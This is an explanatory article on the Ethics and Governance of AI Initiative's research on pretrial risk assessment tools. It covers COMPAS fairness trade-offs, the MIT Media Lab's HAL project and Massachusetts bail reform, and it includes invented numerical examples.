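# The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's work on algorithms in criminal justice

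## Pretrial risk scores and the Initiative that studied them

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a philanthropic fund and research programme that ran from 2017 to 2022. Its two anchor institutions were the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Its grants covered many uses of artificial intelligence, from social media to weapons. One strand concerned American criminal courts, particularly pretrial risk assessment tools, which score how likely an arrested person is to miss court or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. That strand produced the Media Lab's Humanizing AI in Law project (HAL), a Berkman Klein database of the tools, and a 2019 statement by academics that the tools' technical flaws cannot be fixed.

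### From arrest to release

Soon after US police arrest someone, a judge or magistrate decides where that person will wait for trial. No court has yet found them guilty, and the wait can last months. The judge can release them on their own recognizance, meaning on a promise to come back, release them under conditions such as supervision, or keep them in jail. The judge can also set cash bail, a sum the defendant pays to be released and gets back by appearing in court. A defendant who cannot raise the money stays in jail, so cash bail can detain a poor person whom nobody regards as dangerous.

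Criminal law in the United States is mostly state law, with a parallel federal system (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, 2025), and bail rules vary from state to state. The federal rules, in the United States Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), are a useful reference point because they set out the decision in steps. The judge must begin with release on recognizance or on an unsecured bond (a promise to pay if the person fails to appear). The judge may add conditions only if that release would not "reasonably assure" the person's appearance or would endanger someone. These can include a curfew, regular reporting to an agency, no contact with the alleged victim, drug treatment or a bail bond. The judge must choose the least restrictive combination that will reasonably assure appearance and public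 safety, and may not impose a financial condition that results in detention.

Detention is the last option, and it requires a hearing, at which the defendant has a right to a lawyer, and a finding that no combination of conditions would be enough. If the ground for detention is danger to others, clear and convincing evidence must support the facts behind that finding. For certain charges, including serious drug offences, federal law presumes that no conditions will be enough unless the defendant rebuts the presumption.

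A judge who follows these steps has to make a forecast. Congress listed the factors to consider (the charge, the weight of the evidence, and the person's family ties, job, criminal record and history of coming to court) but gave no method for combining them. Risk assessment tools provide an arithmetic one.

### How a score is made

An actuarial tool relies on statistics from past cases instead of an expert's judgment of the individual. Its makers collect records of people whom courts released and choose an outcome to predict, usually a new arrest or a failure to appear. Failure to appear means missing a scheduled court date for any reason, including fleeing, forgetting the date or having no transportation. They then fit a regression, a statistical procedure that weights each recorded fact about a person by how strongly it is associated with the outcome when the other facts stay the same.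 They round the weights to whole-number points. Court staff or software add up a new defendant's points and use cut-offs to sort the total into a band such as "low risk" or "high risk".

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures created in 2013, was developed through this process on a large scale. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, its developers pooled nine datasets with 1,515,051 cases. They kept the 746,525 in which the defendant was free at some point before trial, since a defendant jailed throughout cannot miss court. They then cut 960 candidate factors down to nine. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the organisation that supports courts in using the tool, lists them: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, any other pending charge, prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions,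 missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any past sentence to incarceration. The factors do not include race, income or employment.

Three outputs each use a different subset of the nine factors. Failure to appear and new arrest each get a score from 1 to 6, and the risk of a new violent arrest gets a flag that is either present or absent. Each locality must write its own "Release Conditions Matrix", which matches scores to release conditions, so two counties can attach different conditions to the same score. Judges can still decide otherwise, as APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness* stresses. To convert a failure-to-appear score of 4 into a probability, a judge would need to know how often past defendants with that score missed court.

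Suppose a county looks back at 1,000 people it released last year and finds that 200 of them missed a court date. The *base rate*, the share of released people for whom the predicted event happens, is 20%. A regression on these records gives a weight of 1.2 to having missed court in the past two years and 0.6 to having another charge pending. The county divides both weights by 0.6, so a past missed court date adds 2 points and a pending charge adds 1. It labels anyone with 2 or 3 points high risk.

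| Band (invented data) | People | Missed court | Appeared | Share who missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (2–3 points) | 200 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Low (0–1 points) | 800 | 120 | 680 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The 120 people in the high band who came to court are *false positives*, because the tool marked them as likely to miss it. They make up 15% of the 800 people who appeared, which is the false positive rate. They also make up 60% of the high band, so a person the county calls high risk is more likely to appear than not. The 120 people in the low band who missed court are *false negatives*.

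A tool is well *calibrated* if the risks it predicts match how often the outcome occurs. Suppose the invented county tells its judges that the high band carries a 40% risk of missing court. If about 40% of next year's high band misses court, the tool is well calibrated for that band. Comparing predictions with outcomes in this way is called validation, and it is most useful when the outcomes come from the place where the tool is used. A well-calibrated tool can still be wrong about most people in the high band, since about 60% of them in this example do not miss court.

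*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018), a survey that the Initiative helped to fund, points out that developers of risk scores usually measure crime by arrest. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the data will make that group look more criminal than it is. Developers can also observe outcomes only for people whom judges released, so they must either extrapolate to those who were detained or assume that judges were right to detain them.

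The case for the tools starts with how much judges differ in their release decisions. The Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes a simulation by Jung and colleagues in a jurisdiction where some judges released about half of defendants and others almost 90%. Using a two-item checklist of age and past failures to appear would have reduced the number of people detained by 30%, with no corresponding rise in misconduct. Results from real courts are more mixed. After Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in 2014, release rates rose and misconduct did not change. A study of Kentucky from 2009 to 2016 found only limited evidence that risk assessment reduced incarceration.

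### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial tool from the company Northpointe, was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions, and had followed the defendants' records for two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, against 23% of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, COMPAS had rated 48% of white defendants low risk, against 28% of Black defendants. Northpointe and several researchers replied that a given score corresponded to similar rates of reoffending for both races. Among those with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures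 were correct, but they used different definitions of fairness, and an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short formula. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Then *pN* of them will have the outcome, and the tool catches all of these except the false negatives, a fraction FNR. Call PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who do have the outcome. For every person whom the tool flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the wrongly flagged by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

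FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but the base rate, *p*, differs, the false positive rates must differ too. In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so *p*/(1 − *p*) was about 1.06 and 0.65, respectively. Even a tool with equal PPV and FNR for both groups would therefore have had a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, compared with the ratio of 1.9 that ProPublica found.

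The invented county can illustrate the same point if its 1,000 people are split into two groups of 500 and each band means the same thing in both.

| Invented data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in the high band | 160 | 40 |
| High band: missed court | 64 (40%) | 16 (40%) |
| Low band: missed court | 51 of 340 (15%) | 69 of 460 (15%) |
| Base rate | 23% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 96 of 385 (25%) | 24 of 415 (6%) |

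The tool is perfectly calibrated for each group, yet a person in group A who would have come to court is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as such a person in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and the same equality for people who do not. Risk scores can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can come close only if one of those exceptions is nearly true. The theorem covers any way of assigning risk, including a judge's private estimate, so abolishing the tools would not remove the conflict.

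Unequal error rates do not prove that someone built a biased formula, but a false positive can keep a defendant in jail even when the score is calibrated. Brookings is therefore too quick to treat this mathematics as exposing a flaw in ProPublica's analysis. Chouldechova adds that where a high-risk label brings a stricter penalty, a higher false positive rate in one group places a heavier burden on its members who would not have reoffended. The base rates are also open to doubt because they count arrests and charges. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) corrects a separate mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data. The mistake raised the overall two-year reoffending rate to 45.1% instead of 36.2%, so the base rates above are probably too high as well. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, and ProPublica's main finding still holds.

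### The fund and its grants

The funders were planning the Initiative while this argument was going on. They announced it as a $27 million fund on 10 January 2017, in Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), and LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman named criminal justice among the areas that AI decisions could influence. The usual figure is now $26 million, from a 2022 evaluation of the Initiative by Etulain, Barry and Horváth of the research firm Caribou Digital. They list $10 million each from Hoffman and from Luminate, a philanthropy founded by The Omidyar Group, $5 million from the Knight Foundation and $1 million from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The original announcement also included $1 million from the investor Jim Pallotta, which accounts for the difference.

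About $23 million of this went to 39 grantees for 42 projects. The Miami Foundation managed the money, and a steering committee hired a director, Tim Hwang, to coordinate project selection. The funders wanted what the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset", with quick decisions and little formal process. Most grants outside the anchor institutions went to people whom Hwang or the two centres already knew. The only open call, in 2019, was for projects on AI and the news. On its website, the Initiative listed "AI and Justice" as one of its three areas of work and asked whether causal modelling, which estimates the effects of an action, might lead to a different role for automation in criminal justice.

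Five grants bear on the subject:

| Grantee | Grant | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Berkman Klein Center | $8,314,773 | All its AI work under the Initiative, including criminal justice |
| MIT Media Lab | $6,167,663 | All its AI work under the Initiative, including criminal justice |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $300,000 | Research on pretrial risk assessments, among other projects |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | $235,000 | Court briefs on access to the code of software used in criminal cases |
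| Harvard's engineering school | $135,000 | A study of how judges decide when they can see a pretrial tool's key features |

The Harvard study had produced no publication by the time of the evaluation. The two anchor institutions together received 62% of the money the Initiative awarded, but how much of it they spent on criminal justice is unknown. Etulain and colleagues give only a single total for each institution, which also covers unrelated work on topics such as self-driving cars and the diagnosis of heart disease. Neither the Initiative's website nor the Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative* page has a breakdown. The three smaller grants total $670,000, which also includes some unrelated research.

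The evaluation is the main source on what the Initiative achieved, but its design limits what it can establish. The Miami Foundation commissioned it in August 2021, when most of the projects were over. The evaluators read more than 200 documents supplied by the foundation, mostly proposals and grantees' reports. They completed 30 of the 37 interviews they sought, 25 with grantees, three with the anchor institutions and only two with outsiders. They also surveyed 37 grantees and received eight replies. The Initiative had never written down how its grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators reconstructed that reasoning afterwards. Their evidence of influence in criminal justice comes mostly from grantees' own reports and interviews. Etulain and colleagues write that most of their examples of informing policy "were offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured".

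## The Media Lab's case for studying interventions instead of predicting crime

The Media Lab's work on risk scores came mainly from a team called Humanizing AI in Law (HAL). The project's page, *Humanizing AI in Law (HAL)*, lists six members: the researchers Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Madars Virza, the programme manager Natalie Saltiel, the lab's then director Joi Ito, and Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center. According to the MIT Media Lab, the team wanted to lay the groundwork for a "due-process framework" for auditing and improving AI decisions, particularly decisions by software that judges consult in sentencing.

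HAL has no clear closing date. The Initiative funded the Media Lab in 2017 and 2018, and HAL's main paper came out in February 2018. In 2019 Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle announced the statement on the tools' technical flaws, and some of the team published together again in 2020. The lab now lists all six people as past members and directs readers to MIT's Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values, which is continuing the work.

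*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) argues that both sides of the COMPAS dispute were debating how to predict fairly when they should first have asked whether prediction was the right purpose for a risk assessment.

### Four generations of tools

In the 1920s, courts used risk assessments to choose treatments for offenders rather than to make predictions. A trained professional conducted an interview using a standard list of topics, and nobody checked the results statistically. By the 1970s, critics considered these interviews subjective and inaccurate, and many officials had given up on rehabilitation. A second generation of tools replaced the interview with a regression on fixed facts such as age and criminal record. These tools predicted better but didn't identify anything staff could help an offender change.

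In the 1980s, reformers added "criminogenic needs", problems such as unemployment or drug use that may contribute to crime and that a programme might change. A fourth generation of tools, in the 1990s, also recorded traits such as self-esteem and psychological disorders, which can affect how someone responds to treatment. The tools' purpose had changed, but their makers still used regression to pick the factors. The PSA, which uses nine facts about age and record, is closer to the tools of the 1970s.

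Barabas and colleagues think that a return to pure prediction does harm, because punishment can lead to crime. They cite one study in which high bail, which often results in detention, raised long-term reoffending, and another in which detention weakened defendants' position in plea bargaining. These effects could compound under the PSA. If a detained person pleads guilty to get out of jail, the conviction will count against them at their next arrest, even though the first court's decision to detain them helped produce it.

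### Correlates and causes

The paper's clearest example comes from the researchers Seth Prins and Adam Reich. Many tools for sentencing and probation record "antisocial" attitudes, which can include resentment of the police. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood produces more rearrests and makes residents resent the police. Resentment will then predict rearrest even if it never leads anyone to commit a crime.

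In a hypothetical example, 500 people live under heavy policing and 500 under light policing. Police rearrest 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, regardless of their attitudes. If 400 people in the heavily policed group resent the police, and only 100 in the other group do, police will rearrest 52% of the resentful people and 28% of everyone else. A tool built without data on policing would therefore give resentment a large weight. Yet therapy that removed all resentment would not prevent any rearrests, while lighter policing would prevent many.

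Regression can also miss a cause. If nearly everyone who comes before a court is poor, poverty cannot explain why police rearrest one defendant and not another, so regression gives it little or no weight, even though it may be a large part of why those people are in court. The factors in existing tools also come mostly from research on white men. Critics of the LSI-R, a widely used sentencing and probation tool, found that it neglected well-established routes into crime for women, such as childhood sexual abuse.

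Machine learning does not solve these problems. It can handle more variables in more complicated combinations, which may improve the predictions, but the analyst still keeps any variable that predicts well, regardless of why it does. Making the model easier to interpret helps people see how it arrives at a score, but not what would lower the risk.

The paper's distinction between regression and causal inference is slightly off, because whether a study is causal depends more on where its data come from and which assumptions the researcher can defend than on the fitting method. In the policing example, an analyst who knew how heavily police patrolled each area could add that to the regression, and the weight on resentment would fall to zero. Researchers also use regression to analyse randomised trials.

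### Risk and the effect of an action

A pretrial tool estimates P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y, such as missing court, for people with recorded characteristics X. Someone choosing between actions needs a different quantity. Let Y be 1 if a person misses court and 0 if they appear. Write Y(1) for what a person would do after a reminder call, and Y(0) for what the same person would do without one. The average effect of the call is

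E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average over a group. An effect of −0.1 means that calls prevent 10 missed dates for every 100 people. Nobody can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person, which is why Barabas and colleagues favour randomised trials. If chance alone decides who gets a call, the people with and without calls should be alike on average in every other way, so the difference in their missed dates is an estimate of the effect.

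Suppose a county calls a random half of its medium-risk defendants and a random half of its high-risk ones.

| Invented data | Missed court without a call | Missed court with a call | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium risk | 50 of 200 (25%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | −13 points |
| High risk | 80 of 200 (40%) | 76 of 200 (38%) | −2 points |

Most of the medium-risk people who missed court had forgotten the date. Most of the high-risk people had no way of getting there, and a phone call does not help with that. If staff have time for only 200 calls next year, they would prevent about 4 missed dates by calling the people with the highest scores and about 26 by calling medium-risk people. A free ride might do much more for the high-risk group, but the county would have to test that too. (A real trial would need far more people to tell a 2-point effect from chance.)

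A court that matches risk scores to release conditions without testing the conditions' effects is guessing, because a judge cannot learn those effects from a score. An ankle bracelet, for example, might stop a defendant from working while they wait for trial, as Ito notes in *AI isn't a crystal ball, but it might be a mirror*.

The paper limits machine learning to suggesting hypotheses. Researchers could use it to find features that strongly predict reoffending, then run a trial or a careful observational study to see whether changing any of them helps. This is reasonable, but the search would rank resentment of the police near the top and would miss poverty in places where nearly everyone is poor. Criminologists would have to supply some hypotheses themselves.

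Hwang announced in *AI Initiative Partnering with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group* that part of the Initiative's grant to the group would support work with the Media Lab on causal models as an alternative to prediction. The group published research on pretrial tools, but Etulain and colleagues list no causal tool for courts among the Initiative's products.

### When a judge needs a forecast

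The best reply comes from Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and their co-authors, who point out that a judge deciding whether to jail someone needs to know what that person would do if released. In the notation above, if the action is detention, Y(1) is whether a person misses court when detained. It is 0 for everyone, because a person in jail cannot skip court. For this one action and outcome, the causal effect of detaining people with characteristics X is therefore their predicted risk of missing court if released, with the sign reversed.

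Better forecasts could substantially reduce pretrial crime or jailing. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the economists' 2018 study of real bail decisions. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as defendants with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more defendants at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, an algorithm could have cut pretrial crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without more jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The court had assigned cases to judges at random, so the researchers could use similar defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved.

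This is a convincing answer to the abstract of *Interventions over Predictions*, which rejects any use of machine learning for prediction. Ito's essay is more careful and accepts that prediction can be useful. But the economists' argument covers only what happens before trial. Detention can also make someone lose a job or pressure them into pleading guilty, and if it makes later offending more likely, crimes committed after the case ends will offset some of those it prevented. Judges also have many options between simple release and jail, and a risk score can't replace evidence about which of them work.

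Mullainathan discussed the issue with HAL's leaders in person and agreed to come back for a longer conversation with the team. Ito's *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a class he taught with Zittrain that contrasted Mullainathan's case for algorithms with a paper by Rodrigo Ochigame, an MIT doctoral student who denied that any formula can capture fairness. Ito thought much depended on whether a rearrest is evidence about the person or about the police. If it is mostly about the police, better forecasts of rearrest are of little use. Forecasts of missed court dates would be less affected, because they depend less on where officers patrol.

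HAL's alternative has its own practical problems. Barabas and colleagues cite a survey in which only 16% of criminal justice interventions had been through a randomised evaluation. Correctional facilities are short of resources, and some people object to putting vulnerable defendants in a control group. Barabas and colleagues reply that medicine faced similar problems and now requires trials before a new drug goes on sale. Where a trial is impossible, they would compare people who received an intervention with similar people who did not. A hidden common cause, such as the policing in Prins and Reich's example, could distort that comparison.

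The randomised trials that the paper recommends are best suited to testing services for individuals, such as phone calls and therapy sessions, because courts cannot randomise poverty or a defendant's childhood. Yet the paper criticises existing tools for this same narrow focus on individuals. The trials also don't eliminate the need for forecasting. One of the paper's own examples, a Philadelphia trial of lighter supervision for low-risk offenders, depended on predicting who was low-risk.

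### Scoring the judges

*Studying Up* (Barabas, Doyle and colleagues, 2020), which Dinakar co-wrote, urges data scientists working on pretrial detention, who had nearly always studied defendants, to study the courts. The title borrows a term from anthropology, where "studying up" means doing research on people who hold power.

To reverse the usual practice of scoring defendants, the MIT Media Lab team built a model that assigns risk scores to judges. *Judicial Risk Assessment* defines its target as the likelihood that a judge will violate the Constitution "by unlawfully incarcerating someone before their trial". The lab calls the project speculative, and its summary gives neither a dataset nor an accuracy figure. A judge who would object to such a score has a reason to reexamine the scores courts give defendants.

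If used as a working tool, the model would have most of the faults that HAL found in the originals. Someone would have to decide which past detentions were unlawful, and higher courts have not ruled on most of them. Judges who receive more serious cases might look worse than their colleagues. A high score also would not show how to change a judge's behavior.

Economists have since rated judges on a more conventional measure, how well they predict the risk of misconduct. Rambachan (2024), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, used the same data as the 2018 bail study and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about that risk. This is also research on the powerful, but it assumes that a good judge is a good forecaster, an idea HAL wanted to challenge.

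### What happens when judges see a score

Showing a judge a score is itself an intervention, so researchers can test it with the method HAL recommended. The first such trial in a real court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. D. James Greiner, whom *Interventions over Predictions* cites on the legal profession's reluctance to run experiments, worked on the trial.

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which reuses the data, reports an assignment period of 30 months between 2017 and 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that prosecutors could not exploit this because only the clerk knew the upcoming numbers. The PSA came with a recommendation that combined its scores with the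 county's policy. The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is release on a promise to return.

The scores made no clear difference to the quality of decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, across 1,891 cases, judges who saw the PSA followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but rates of false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly between cases with and without the PSA. This held across gender and race. The 70% figure is also weak evidence that the PSA influenced judges, because they often made the same choice it recommended without seeing it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), another analysis of the trial, shows that in 54.1% of the cases without a PSA, the judge chose a signature bond and the hidden recommendation was the same.

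In the same analysis, the PSA's recommendations had a higher false positive rate than the judge's unaided decisions, so always following them would probably have led to cash bail for more people who would not have reoffended. This estimate is less direct, because the trial had no cases decided by the PSA's recommendations alone. It does not contradict the 2018 simulations, because they used a far more elaborate model than the PSA and because Dane County's recommendations also reflected how much risk the county was willing to accept.

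Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the null result too much weight when they treat it as a sign that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The 2020 analysis covers only one judge, so it cannot show how judges in general respond, however many cases it includes. That judge also saw scores in some cases but not in others, and may have applied lessons from the scored cases to the rest, which would make the measured effect smaller.

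The Dane County trial was one of a series. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from another, in Utah, where researchers randomised by defendant, so that a person who was arrested again stayed in the same group. Utah judges made their first decision online without seeing the defendant, using the charges, a police affidavit and whatever criminal history they chose to look up. A score might well matter more there than at a live hearing, so the Dane County result may not apply in Utah.

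Studies without randomisation suggest larger effects on incarceration, but they are less reliable. Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies in a 2019 meta-analysis, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration after courts adopted risk tools. That would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. The review calls this a small reduction, which understates it, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

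Judges often override the tools, and the results depend on the judge. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that a sentencing tool's influence shrank over time, and that departures from its advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people with aggravating circumstances or violent charges. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though having such an address had little to do with misconduct.

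So far, the evidence gives reformers little reason to hope that risk scores alone will greatly reduce jail populations. It also makes HAL's claim that predictive tools fuel mass incarceration less plausible. *Interventions over Predictions* bases that claim largely on the fact that use of the tools and incarceration both grew from the 1970s onwards.

The Initiative also paid for an experiment on judges. Hwang announced the grant to Finale Doshi-Velez's lab at Harvard's engineering school in *AI Initiative Supporting Prototypes Linking Legal and Technical Interpretability*. The lab was to build a tool that explains automated assessments in bail and credit decisions, then run a randomised trial of how the explanations affect experts' choices.

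The results were still unpublished when Etulain and colleagues wrote their evaluation. A likely product of the grant is *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a laboratory study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA. Its subject and timing fit, but the connection is unconfirmed. The study used counterfactual explanations, which describe how a score would change if some fact about the defendant were different, such as having one fewer missed court date. The title expresses an obvious objection a judge might raise. HAL's researchers would also have objected that a judge who knows which fact would lower the score still does not know what would bring the defendant back to court.

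## Berkman Klein's advice to Massachusetts and its database of tools

Massachusetts came close to requiring pretrial risk prediction a few months before HAL published its case against prediction. On 27 October 2017, the state Senate passed Senate Bill 2185, *An Act relative to criminal justice reform*. One clause required the state's pretrial service, subject to funding, to "create or choose a risk assessment tool" to help judges decide whom to release. The tool had to be tested in Massachusetts to find and remove economic, racial, gender or other bias. Senators also adopted an amendment giving the public and defence lawyers access to the tool's risk factors, data, validation and audits.

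### The open letter

Thirteen days later, 11 researchers at Harvard and MIT wrote *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that risk tools "may have a place" in criminal justice and could sometimes improve on existing practice. But they wanted the state to study the subject and settle its policy before requiring a tool, or at the very least before developing, buying or using one. They signed as individuals, but most of them worked on the Initiative. The signatories included the five people who wrote *Interventions over Predictions*, which opposes prediction much more strongly.

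The first of the letter's five groups of demands concerns bias. The researchers wanted the state to choose its fairness criteria in advance and to write rules for proxies, which are facts such as housing or employment status that can stand in for race or class. California was then considering a bill to remove housing and employment status from its tools, which would have made counties rework tools they were already using. The Senate's single sentence on bias was too vague. Definitions of fairness can conflict, as the COMPAS dispute showed, so an order to "eliminate" bias means little until someone chooses a definition.

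The researchers also wanted validation in each jurisdiction, regular tests of error rates by race and gender, and an independent group, possibly a standing commission, to oversee the checks.

For deployment, they demanded training for everyone who handles the scores, records that auditors could use, and a pretrial agency independent of the probation service. They also asked for a decision-making framework that reflected research on which release conditions lower which risks. This is a milder form of HAL's main concern, since they wanted courts to add tested interventions to predictions rather than replace the predictions.

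The fourth demand was for tools that separate the risks of missing a hearing, fleeing and committing a new crime. Someone likely to miss court because of mental illness needs a different response from someone likely to commit a violent crime. The PSA already met part of this demand, though it did not distinguish between fleeing and forgetting a hearing.

Massachusetts law made the separation more important than the researchers indicated. In August 2017 the state's highest court had ruled in *Brangan v. Commonwealth* that judges may not consider dangerousness when they set the amount of bail. A prosecutor who wants a defendant jailed as dangerous must ask for a separate hearing. The researchers did not mention *Brangan* in their letter, and they listed new crime among the risks that may be relevant to bail. Judges could have used only one of the PSA's three outputs, the failure-to-appear score,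 to set a bail amount.

The researchers compared buying risk tools to buying electronic voting machines, as local governments did after the disputed 2000 election. Almost 20 years later, many governments were still tied to unreliable machines, and some vendors had used intellectual property claims to obstruct audits. The letter recommends that Massachusetts consider building its own tool and, if it buys one instead, set conditions on openness and fairness.

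### Where "high risk" begins

Barabas and colleagues also told legislators that deciding which scores count as high risk is "a matter of policy, not math". To see why, suppose that in the invented county from earlier, 60% of defendants with 3 points miss court, along with 33% of those with 2 points, 20% of those with 1 point and 13% of those with none. The county could set the cutoff for high risk at 1, 2 or 3 points.

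| Points needed for "high risk" (invented data) | People labelled high risk | Missed court | Appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 or more | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 1 or more | 400 | 120 | 280 |

The tool and its accuracy are the same in every row. To choose between them, the county has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose it plans to jail everyone with the label, and considers jailing one person who would have appeared to be as bad as *w* missed court dates. Jailing someone with probability *p* of missing court is then worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *w*(1 − *p*), or

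*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

If *w* is 1, the threshold is 50% and only people with 3 points qualify. If *w* is 1/3, the threshold falls to 25% and people with 2 points qualify too. If *w* is 2, the threshold is 67% and the county should jail nobody based on this score. The county can use past data to estimate the consequences of each threshold, but not to determine *w*. Depending on the *w* it chooses, it could therefore use the same tool to justify jailing 200 people or none.

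### From mandate to study commission

The House of Representatives was writing its own bill when the letter arrived, and negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a final text.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 October 2017 | Senate passes its bill, with the risk tool clause |
| 6 November 2017 | House committee reports its own text |
| 9 November 2017 | Researchers send the first letter |
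| 13–14 November 2017 | House adopts an amended text |
| 30 November 2017 | Legislators appoint a committee to reconcile the bills |
| Spring 2018 | Researchers send a second letter |
| 4 April 2018 | The committee reports the final text |
| 13 April 2018 | The governor signs the law |

The final law did not mandate a risk tool. It created a special commission on bail, whose first task was to evaluate whether judges could use risk factors in bail decisions. It also set up a modest pretrial service to reduce unnecessary detention and remind defendants of court dates.

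Etulain and colleagues count this as a policy success for the Initiative and write that legislators changed the bill in line with the researchers' recommendations. Their sources are reports by Berkman Klein and the Media Lab and an interview with Ito, who signed the letter. But the Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Justice*, a review of the project's first year, describes the two letters and the change in the bill without claiming that the letters caused the change. The second letter, like the first, favoured research over immediate statewide adoption. If the researchers sent it in spring, it had little time to influence the bill, because the negotiators finished on 4 April.

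The law met the researchers' main request, which was to study first. They had also asked for a pretrial agency independent of probation, but legislators put the new service inside the probation department and gave it no new money.

Legislators' accounts give other causes. State senator Will Brownsberger (2017), in *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package*, a post he rewrote after the law passed, explains why the Senate gave up its whole "road map" for bail decisions. Negotiators heard steady criticism from people they had expected to support it, and came to believe that the plan would encourage judges to impose more conditions on people who had not been convicted. They then fell back on an approach much closer to the House bill, which wrote the *Brangan* decision into statute. Brownsberger mentions neither the letters nor the risk tool.

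His explanation fits the objections of the Massachusetts Bail Fund, a charity that pays bail for people who cannot afford it. In comments that its volunteers posted under Brownsberger's article, the fund opposed the risk tool, the new pretrial department and any use of bail to protect public safety. His explanation fits the letter less well, because the researchers asked for money to handle a larger supervision caseload and did not warn against more supervision.

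State representative Jay Livingstone (2018) writes in *190th Session Wrap Up* that he and Representative Rogers filed the amendment to create the study commission. They wanted it to examine whether a risk tool was feasible and what biases it might have, which closely resembles the researchers' request. The timing allows for influence, since the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *House No. 4011* (2017), the committee text from three days before the letter, ends with study commissions on court fines and the state crime laboratory but not on bail. But Livingstone does not say when he filed the amendment or where the idea came from.

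The letters may have helped persuade some legislators, but the evidence for that is mostly timing and resemblance. Opposition from bail reformers is the better-documented reason for the Senate's retreat.

### What the commission decided

The Massachusetts bail reform special commission met six times in 2019. Its members included legislators, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, and a lawyer from the Massachusetts Bail Fund held the American Civil Liberties Union's seat. The commission's *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019) recommends against risk tools "at this time" and recommends keeping cash bail until the effects of *Brangan* and the new law are clearer.

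The commission argued mainly that Massachusetts did not have the problem that risk tools are supposed to solve. In fiscal year 2018, 12.6% of defendants failed to appear. In 2016, judges in the state's lower courts jailed about 9% of defendants before trial, and 86% of those they released made every court date. The commission concluded that judges seemed to be deciding well and that the harm from existing tools would probably outweigh any small improvement.

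These figures support the claim that a tool could not do much to raise appearance rates or reduce the jail population, but they are poor evidence that judges were jailing the right people. If 86% of all defendants would come to court when released, judges who jailed 9% of them at random would also see about 86% of the rest appear. To judge the decisions, the commission would have needed an estimate of how the jailed defendants would have behaved, which the economists tried to provide in their 2018 bail study.

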